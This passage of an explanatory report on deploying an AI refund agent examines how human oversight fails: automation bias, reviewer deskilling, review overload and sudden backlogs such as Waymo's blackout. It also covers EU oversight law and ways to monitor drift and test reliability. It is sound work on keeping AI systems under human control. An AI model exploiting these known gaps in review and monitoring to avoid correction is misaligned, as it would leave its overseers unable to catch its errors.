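| A refusal that the customer disputes | Clerk who can overturn it | Answerability, and possibly the law |
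| Widening the envelope, or switching the agent off | One named manager | Answerability |

Reserving these decisions for people costs little if they are rare. Suppose that 100 requests for an exception and 200 cancellations on full flights a month would otherwise go through without a clerk. At €6 to handle each exception and €4 to confirm each cancellation, the company pays an extra €1,400 a month, or €0.14 per request averaged over all requests. Its saving compared with people alone falls from €4.24 to €4.10 per request. If a tenth of all requests needed a clerk from the beginning, the extra cost would be up to €0.60 per request, and the company should check whether it has defined exceptions too broadly.

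Over time, fewer kinds of requests should fall outside the envelope. When the rail-and-fly product is new, clerks handle every request about it. After fifty or so, they will probably know which rules apply and where the records are misleading. The company can then write the rules down, use these requests to prepare the agent, test it on new ones, and move the product into the envelope if the agent passes. Requests for exceptions are different because, although more data may show what clerks usually decide, managers still have to choose whether the company should do the same.

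## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

The travel company's clerks review about 3,000 of the agent's escalated drafts a month, and its cost figures are based on the assumption that 95 per cent of the answers are right after review. About 26.5 per cent of the drafts are wrong before review, so the clerks start with about 795 errors and leave 150. If they never make a right answer wrong, they catch 81 per cent of the errors. But the success rate after review can be high even when reviewers catch few errors. Only 3 per cent of the answers the agent finishes alone are wrong, so a clerk assigned to spot-check those could approve every one unread, catch no errors, and still have a success rate of 97 per cent.

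The more useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects. If the clerks caught only half of the errors in escalated drafts, they would miss about 400 instead of 150, and the company's total errors per month would rise from 360 to about 610, even though the agent's accuracy and the escalation threshold stayed the same.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms: omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A clerk makes a commission error if she follows the system's advice to approve a voucher in March despite having the new cash rule open on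 her screen.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which physicians scored lower on diagnosis when a language model's advice contained errors. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

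Experience gives reviewers some protection against the system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Nobody classified the images without a suggestion, so some of the drop in accuracy may be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder to classify.

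Human reviewers don't always defer to the system. According to Green, police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were, whereas US judges often overrule recommendations to release defendants. He also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So a company can't assume that its reviewers trust the agent too much.

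### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the work left to people harder. She wrote about industrial plants where operators control a continuous process, and included some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Lisanne Bainbridge argues in "Ironies of Automation" that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave him the rest. He then has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

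Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored the system for a long time may perform like a novice. Operators take over only when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

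An operator who has to take over from an automated system needs to work out what has gone wrong. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching can't replace this practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The operator also needs to know the recent state of the process. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to intervene suddenly must decide with very little information.

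Monitoring the system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a system because it makes better decisions than the operator, who can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

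Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training. People rarely need to intervene in these systems, so without training they would have little practice when they had to handle the hardest cases.

Her argument applies only partly to the travel company. Clerks who review 3,000 drafts a month still get plenty of practice, and they can usually take time over a file. But they no longer handle the routine refunds that teach new clerks what a normal booking looks like. The greater risk comes if the company has to switch the agent off after two years and return all 10,000 requests to staff, some of whom have never settled a request from scratch.

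Some skills last longer without practice than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator by hand. Their control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures, which are cognitive skills of the kind office reviewers depend on.

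*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the same effect in visual searches. People looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half of the pictures contained one and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Reading refund files is a different task, but the result suggests that the company should worry more about spot-checks of accepted answers than about reviews of escalated drafts. More than a quarter of the escalated drafts are wrong, so clerks who review them have a reason to stay alert. Only 3 in every 100 accepted answers are wrong, and spot-checking them will get harder as the agent improves and errors become rarer.

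### Detection without AI after a period of using it

A study of colonoscopy is the best-known recent evidence that working with AI may affect how well people perform without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covered four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

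| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The first measure fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The difference in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not change.

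The study was observational, and the centres changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the change had the largest falls, so some of the decline may be a return to normal after a period of unusually high rates.

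The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent before the software arrived, although the adjusted difference could be due to chance. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection. A change in the patients would explain lower rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that doctors in earlier trials may have done worse without AI because they had become used to it, which would have made the software look more helpful than it was.

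Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, they had an average of 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, as the researchers assume. More training would do little to correct a lapse in attention. A trial that randomly assigned doctors or centres to work with or without AI for several months would better separate these explanations.

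### More output than people can review

Reviewers also have less time per case when AI increases the amount of work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

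Pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026. The company's total was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
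| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved the rest without comment. If the starting shares apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9). But a silent approval can follow careful reading, and the AI reviewers may have found some of the problems that people no longer looked for.

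Developers at the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. This makes a surge of obvious, damaging errors unlikely. He et al. also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

But a change is reverted only if someone notices a defect, traces it to that change and chooses to undo it. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take longer to cause trouble. A constant revert rate also hides growth in the number of reverts, which triples if the number of pull requests triples. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't determine whether these fixed old defects or new ones. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company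 had changed the review that decides what gets merged.

A flat revert rate after a company reduces human review could also mean that reviewers rarely caught the kind of error that leads to a revert. The company can't tell which explanation is right without measuring how often reviewers catch such errors.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors whom the study classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 per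 cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. In another open-source study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by a person working with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them.

### When many cases need a person at once

Average workload is a poor guide to staffing because changes in the work send many cases to reviewers at once. This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is right.

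Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars mostly continued by themselves at first, but requests built up as the blackout lasted into the evening. Waymo then suspended its service.

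KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars were stuck for two minutes or more. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, records that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo told the hearing that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when few cars need help at once. SFCTA notes that the company declined to give the ratio of operators to cars in service, so it's unclear how many operators were on duty that evening. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waiting cars also blocked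 one another. In a post for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith warned that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

The explanation that a backlog of requests stopped the cars comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how people understand the incident. But it fits what the city observed, and it isn't especially flattering to the company. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The checks had worked for a small fleet in small outages but had become a hazard. Waymo's product director told ABC7 News that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to request confirmation (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This prevents the backlog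 by removing human checks, so it is an improvement only if the cars are usually right without them.

The travel company's own safeguards could produce the same kind of surge. Under its operating envelope, staff receive every request when a new refund rule takes effect, until somebody has updated and retested the agent. Suppose clerks can handle 120 requests a day and normally receive 100. During a five-day retest they receive 330 a day, and 1,050 requests pile up. The last customer in the queue waits about nine days. Once the agent is back, the clerks can handle only 20 extra requests a day, so the backlog takes more than seven weeks to clear. They will be tempted to approve drafts without reading them long before it does.

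### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that ranks job applicants but probably not an agent that handles small refunds. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

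Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU has postponed the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that explain how to comply.

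The articles describe what overseers should be able to do, but not how many errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had learned to evaluate AI output and still did worse when it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the law divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour.

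Green objects to oversight requirements more generally. He reviewed 41 policy documents, mostly on government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human input. He argues that an organisation can get around the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output, that discretion doesn't help much if people override algorithms in the wrong cases, and that none of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely enough to test.

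Green's second objection is that these policies create a false sense of security. A government may adopt an algorithm it would otherwise reject because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. When the person doesn't, the vendor and the officials who chose the system face less accountability for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, with both subject to democratic review.

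The evidence he cites is mostly about risk scores and other predictions from before language models were common, and it includes cases in which staff corrected errors. It supports his demand for evidence in each case, because the quality of review varies so much between settings, but it doesn't show that human review is useless. A company can meet his demand more easily than a government can, because it can test its own reviewers.

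### Ways to improve review

The most direct way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch is to plant some. A supervisor adds drafts with known mistakes to the review queue, and software blocks payment on them. Real past errors work better than invented ones, which clerks may learn to recognise. If the travel company plants 100 errors a month and clerks catch 80, the true catch rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. If it plants 20 and clerks catch 16, the range widens to between 58 and 92 per cent. At €4 per review, 100 planted errors cost €400 a month.

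Planted errors may also help people stay alert. In a 2007 study of searches for rare objects, Wolfe and colleagues gave participants short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Participants then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. This suggests that clerks who spot-check accepted answers could start with a short practice set in which half of the answers are wrong, although the study tested searches of images, not paperwork.

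Bainbridge warned against the cruder method of raising the failure rate of the system itself, because operators then stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The company should therefore tell clerks that it plants errors, reveal each one soon afterwards, and keep the number low.

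Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the advice. Among the 199 participants, who were not professionals, those made to think first relied less on wrong advice than those who simply saw the advice with an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging result from 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who first gave a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

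Recording an answer first therefore makes reviewers more independent but not necessarily more accurate. If clerks answered all 3,000 escalated requests before seeing a draft, each request would cost about €6 instead of €4, or €6,000 more a month. At €60 per error, they would have to avoid 100 of their 150 remaining errors to cover the extra cost. Recording an answer first makes more sense for the few hundred most expensive requests, and for a random sample to measure how often clerks change their answer after seeing the draft.

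The evidence for workload limits is indirect. He and colleagues didn't test a limit, but the rise in silent approvals suggests that review becomes less thorough as the load grows. They recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without it. The travel company could cap the number of drafts each clerk reviews per day and rank the queue by the cost of an error. When a surge exceeds the cap, small refunds would wait or go through under a rule that managers have already approved. Without such a rule, clerks skim drafts to keep up, which lets some through without proper review.

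The company also needs spare reviewers for days when the agent is unavailable or the work has changed. It can train staff from other departments and test the arrangement by switching the agent off on a day when few requests arrive. California has a similar problem with driverless cars, and from July 2026 a state law requires their operators to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds, KQED reports.

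Bainbridge's argument implies that people should regularly practice without AI. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Experts whom The Decoder cites on the colonoscopy study also recommend regular practice without AI. But the doctors in that study performed almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the decline, frequent work without AI did not prevent it.

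For the travel company, practice is worth paying for mainly because staff may one day have to take over from the agent. Suppose clerks settle 500 ordinary requests a month from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer. This would cost about €3,000 a month, or €0.30 per request averaged over all 10,000. New clerks would learn what routine bookings look like, and experienced ones would have to apply the current rules themselves.

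## How long does a test result stay valid, and what shows that it has expired?

The travel company's confidence threshold, operating envelope and staffing plan all depend on one round of tests. How long test results stay valid varies greatly between systems. Guan and colleagues describe models for predicting deaths in hospital, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, that remained useful for more than a year. They also describe seven models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but whose risk estimates stopped matching the real rates. Similarly, the company's agent could still give doubtful requests the lowest scores even if the error rate at a score of 85 doubled.

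### An interviewing agent over five months

The most detailed evidence on an agent in use comes from *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper by Zhang and Esposito (October 2026). They studied Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Its owner, micro1, recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work, and uses Zara to conduct tens of thousands of interviews a week.

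From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Their form had nine groups of questions on topics such as conversation structure, delays and sound quality. The main measure was the average across the nine groups, which the paper calls the stability index. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound that no longer matched the picture.

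The authors are not independent of micro1, which supplies people for AI training and gains if companies conclude that they need regular human evaluation. The firm's page for an earlier paper, *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), lists Esposito as its chief economist and Zhang as a researcher at Harvard University. Both also wrote *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with micro1's chief executive, and micro1 uses a favourable comment from Esposito to advertise Zara. The study of the agent does include results unfavourable to the firm, such as a rise in critical failures after an update, and the authors don't claim that evaluation caused the agent to improve. Still, an independent study of another agent would be more useful than a second one from micro1.

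### Differences between reviewers

Reviewer A scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's scores on the index were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

B was stricter than A mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. The two agreed on whether the video had frozen, and B flagged fewer critical failures than A did. Adding a fixed number of points to all of B's scores would therefore have corrected some questions and distorted others.

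To separate the agent from its reviewers, Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

y = θₜ + γᵣ + ε

Here θₜ is the agent's reliability in batch t, γᵣ is the severity of reviewer r, and ε is random variation, including how hard the interview was. Within a batch, θₜ is the same for both reviewers, so the gap between their average scores estimates the difference in severity. Removing that difference from B's scores puts all the batches on A's scale.

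The correction changed the conclusion. The plain average of all scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, because B had arrived while the agent was improving and his low scores cancelled out most of the gain. The corrected average rose by 0.102 a month, and A's scores alone rose by 0.124. Over the whole period, the corrected and smoothed index rose by 0.53.

The method assumes that neither reviewer got harder recordings than the other and that each reviewer's severity stayed the same. The second assumption is only roughly true, because the gap between them varied from 0.53 to 0.90 between batches. If A had become more lenient over the summer, her scores would also show an improvement that never happened. Support tickets offer a partial check. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Their absolute number didn't fall,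 but the number of interviews roughly doubled. This is consistent with the agent improving, though applicants' willingness to complain may also have changed.

The index also failed to reflect the most serious problem. While the index was rising in the spring, the rate of critical failures rose from 2.8 to 6.3 per cent, and it returned to 2.5 per cent only in August. For a pre-release version of the agent, reviewers' overall rating dropped from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, although their scores on the nine groups of questions hardly changed. The form didn't cover whatever was wrong, so it's sensible to keep one open question about overall quality.

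The travel company could make the same mistake with its own markers. Suppose one experienced employee marks 97 per cent of the agent's refunds as right, and another marks 93 per cent of similar refunds that way. If the second employee starts doing half of the marking, the average drops to 95 per cent, and a manager may blame the agent. To prevent this, the company can keep at least one marker through every round and give both markers a random share of each batch. If a language model does the marking, a new version of that model counts as a new marker.

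### Movement between updates

micro1's engineers updated the live agent on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The largest single jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the nearest earlier update. Zhang and Esposito offer three explanations and can't choose between them. Somebody may have changed a setting that the log doesn't cover, the vendor may have altered the model, or the applicants may have changed. Software jobs did rise from 17 to 27 per cent of interviews between March and May.

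They estimate that unlogged changes moved the index by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week (95 per cent interval 0.041 to 0.180). Unpredictable movements partly cancel out, so their variance adds up, and not their size. If P is the variance of the company's estimate just after a test and q is the variance that each week adds, then after s weeks the variance is

P + qs

With q = 0.086² ≈ 0.0074 and P ≈ 0.003 (worked back from the published results), the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.18 after four weeks, 0.25 after eight and 0.30 after twelve. The paper compares these values with 0.20, the change in the index around the April update, which was the largest of the three. The uncertainty reaches that size when

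s = (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

From then on, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around its biggest update.

The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a range from 1 to 21 weeks. It also depends almost entirely on the jump in late May, without which the estimated drift is zero. The study is good evidence that an agent can change substantially while its update log is empty, but poor evidence that other companies' results expire after five weeks. A refund agent with a fixed model version and a complete record of settings might change much less, and one with a seasonal mix of customers might change more.

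### How often to test

The model behind these estimates also gives a rule for scheduling tests. Just after a test, the company knows fairly well how reliable its agent is. As the estimate gets older, the company is more likely to leave a fault in place or to spend its effort on the wrong one. The model assumes that the resulting loss is proportional to the variance of the estimate. If each unit of variance costs k a week, then the expected weekly loss grows by kq for every week since the last test. Over an interval of h weeks it averages kqh/2. A test round that costs c adds c/h a week, so the weekly cost that depends on the interval is

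c/h + kqh/2

This is lowest when c/h² = kq/2, which gives the best interval:

h* = √(2c/(kq))

Suppose that a round of testing costs the travel company €2,000 and that kq is €250. The best interval is then √(4,000/250), or four weeks:

| Interval | Testing, per week | Loss from outdated results, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | €1,000 | €250 | €1,250 |
| 4 weeks | €500 | €500 | €1,000 |
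| 8 weeks | €250 | €1,000 | €1,250 |
| 12 weeks | €167 | €1,500 | €1,667 |

If the agent's reliability drifts four times as fast, kq rises to €1,000 and the best interval halves to two weeks. The company doesn't need to know kq exactly, since an interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25 per cent more.

If kq is €250, then four weeks after a test the company expects to lose €1,000 a week through faults that a new test would have let it fix. At €60 per error, that is about 17 errors among 2,300 weekly requests. The company can estimate kq from its own records by counting, at each retest, the errors that an earlier test would have prevented. As for c, micro1 paid its reviewers about $7,800 a month, or roughly $3,600 for each fortnight of scoring.

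Industrial engineers have used similar reasoning since the 1950s to decide how often to sample goods from a production line. It depends on several assumptions:

- Reliability drifts at a steady rate and is as likely to rise as to fall.
- The test is precise compared with the drift since the last one. If it is noisy, the best interval is somewhat shorter.
- Losses grow with the square of the company's misjudgement.
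- The company can repair what it finds, in proportion to the size of the fault.

The last assumption is the easiest to overlook. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation has no value if it can't change what the company repairs. micro1 received findings every two weeks but changed its live agent only three times in five months. The paper takes this as a sign that the firm had more findings than it could act on, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. The travel company can respond on the day of a bad result, without waiting for a new release, by narrowing the envelope or sending every request to review.

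The formula doesn't suit sudden changes. When nobody told the agent about the new refund rule, the cost per request rose from €3.56 to €7.34, an increase of about €8,700 a week. With a test every four weeks, a change on a random date comes two weeks before the next test on average, so the delay would cost about €17,400. A test on the day the rule took effect would cost €2,000. A known change therefore needs its own test, though a regular schedule is still useful for changes that nobody notices.

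### When correct answers arrive late or never

Between tests, the company usually can't tell how often the agent is currently wrong, because errors may only show up later. Leest and colleagues give the example of a loan that defaults months after the lending decision, and fraud may come to light only when a customer disputes a charge. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that organisations therefore use changes in the data as a substitute for measuring performance.

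The usual procedure compares recent inputs with a reference period. For a number such as the refund amount, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

F(x) is the share of requests for x or less. If 60 per cent of last spring's requests were for €100 or less and 45 per cent of this week's are, the gap at €100 is 0.15. D is the largest such gap at any value of x. Software calculates D for each field and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

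A statistical test of this kind can limit how often it finds a difference when there is none, but at the usual 5 per cent level, a company that watches 40 fields would still get about two false alarms in each check. The test also shows only whether the data have changed, not whether the agent makes more mistakes. Leest and colleagues cite practitioner studies in which drift statistics correlated weakly with loss of performance. A failed database join can blank a whole group of fields and do little harm, while a short delay in updating one important field can do a lot. The statistics would also miss the new refund rule, because the requests looked the same as before.

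It is therefore better to treat drift as a reason to check the model than as a reason to retrain it. When drift is moderate, the rule that Rahman and Tabassum tested on loans recalibrates the model only if its risk estimates have also become inaccurate. But the rule requires real outcomes, which arrive late for loans. The travel company should also track the agent's share of refusals, average payment and number of tool calls. These are easy to record, and a renamed ticket field would probably make refusals jump within a day.

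### Disagreement between models

A different approach looks for cases on which plausible models disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, call their version D3M. It has three steps:

1. Developers train the model with a last layer that represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one.
2. They draw many random samples of familiar cases. For each sample, they compare a set of these plausible models with the main model and record the highest rate of disagreement.
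3. In use, the monitor does the same with each new batch. It raises an alarm if disagreement exceeds, say, 90 per cent of the recorded values.

With that threshold, about 10 per cent of checks on unchanged data lead to a false alarm. Under further assumptions about the kind of shift, the team proves that D3M detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. These are its average detection rates on three datasets where performance really did fall:

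| Data | Batch of 10 cases | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs of objects, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied so much between training runs that the drop from 38 to 25 per cent is probably noise. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart disease data, with 57 per cent for 20 cases and 82 per cent for 50, but it needs the original training data and has to adjust a model for each check.

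D3M did well at ignoring harmless change. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from each later half-year. The model's accuracy barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected it.

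A company that rents a language model can't rebuild the model's last layer. It could instead track how often two agents disagree on live requests, but this method has no such guarantee, and it would miss an outdated refund rule that both agents share.

### A few true answers and many estimated ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring avoids that problem by including some true answers. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a second model estimates the right answers for many cases, and people supply them for a few. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

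R̂ = E_many + (T_few − E_few)

E_many is the second model's estimate of the error rate on the large set. T_few is the true error rate on the small set, and E_few is the second model's estimate of it. The bracketed term corrects the second model's bias.

Suppose a language model checks 1,500 refunds and flags 6 per cent as wrong. Staff check 200 others and find 18 errors, or 9 per cent, while the model flags 10 of the same 200, or 5 per cent. The model's rate is 4 points too low on those 200, so adding 4 points to its 6 per cent gives a combined estimate of 10 per cent. This is more precise than the staff's 9 per cent alone if the model usually agrees with staff about individual refunds. If it seldom does, the method gives the model's estimates less weight.

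The monitor then calculates a lower bound for the average error rate since monitoring began, and an upper bound for the error rate in the original test. It raises an alarm when the lower bound is higher than the upper bound plus a tolerance the company chooses. The chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however long, stays below a set limit. This holds even if the second model is poor, as long as the cases with true answers are a random sample. In most of the experiments the limit was 25 per cent, which is fairly loose.

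The combined method gave a modest gain over using only the true answers. In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions, and the researchers introduced harder ones partway through. Each time step supplied one question with a true answer and 15 without. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the true answers did so at about step 530. In a test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the monitor using only true answers at about step 800, while a method without any true answers never raised one. Better second models helped. With GPT-4.1, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450.

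If the travel company marked 10 refunds a day and had a model judge 150 more, delays like those in the first language-model comparison would last about 22 days instead of 25. The company may not have to pay for the marking. If its clerks settle 500 ordinary requests a month from scratch to keep in practice, the agent can process the same requests without acting on them, and the company can use the clerks' answers as the correct ones after someone checks any disagreements.

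An average taken since monitoring began is slow to reflect a sudden change. Suppose the error rate is 3.6 per cent for a year, then jumps to 9.9 per cent after a rule change. With a tolerance of 2 points, the average takes more than five months to cross the limit, even before any allowance for uncertainty. If the company had restarted the monitor a month before the jump, the average would cross the limit in about two weeks. Restarting after every full test is therefore sensible, though each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

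### False alarms and delay

Every monitor has an alert threshold, and lowering it detects real failures sooner but interrupts people with more false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues warn about alert fatigue particularly when batches are small, because the estimates are noisier.

The travel company can compare the cost of false alarms with the cost of detecting failures late. A weekly check with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms a year. If each leads to a €2,000 test, the annual cost is about €10,400. A stricter threshold with a 1 per cent rate would reduce this to about €1,000. But a failure like the missed refund rule costs €8,700 a week, so if the company has one such failure a year, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if it delays detection by no more than about a week. A longer delay would be acceptable in a workflow with cheaper errors or more expensive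 tests. The calculation also depends on people taking the tenth alarm as seriously as the first. Frequent alarms are easier to manage if the first response is cheaper, such as marking 50 recent refunds before ordering a full test.

### Vendor updates under a fixed model name

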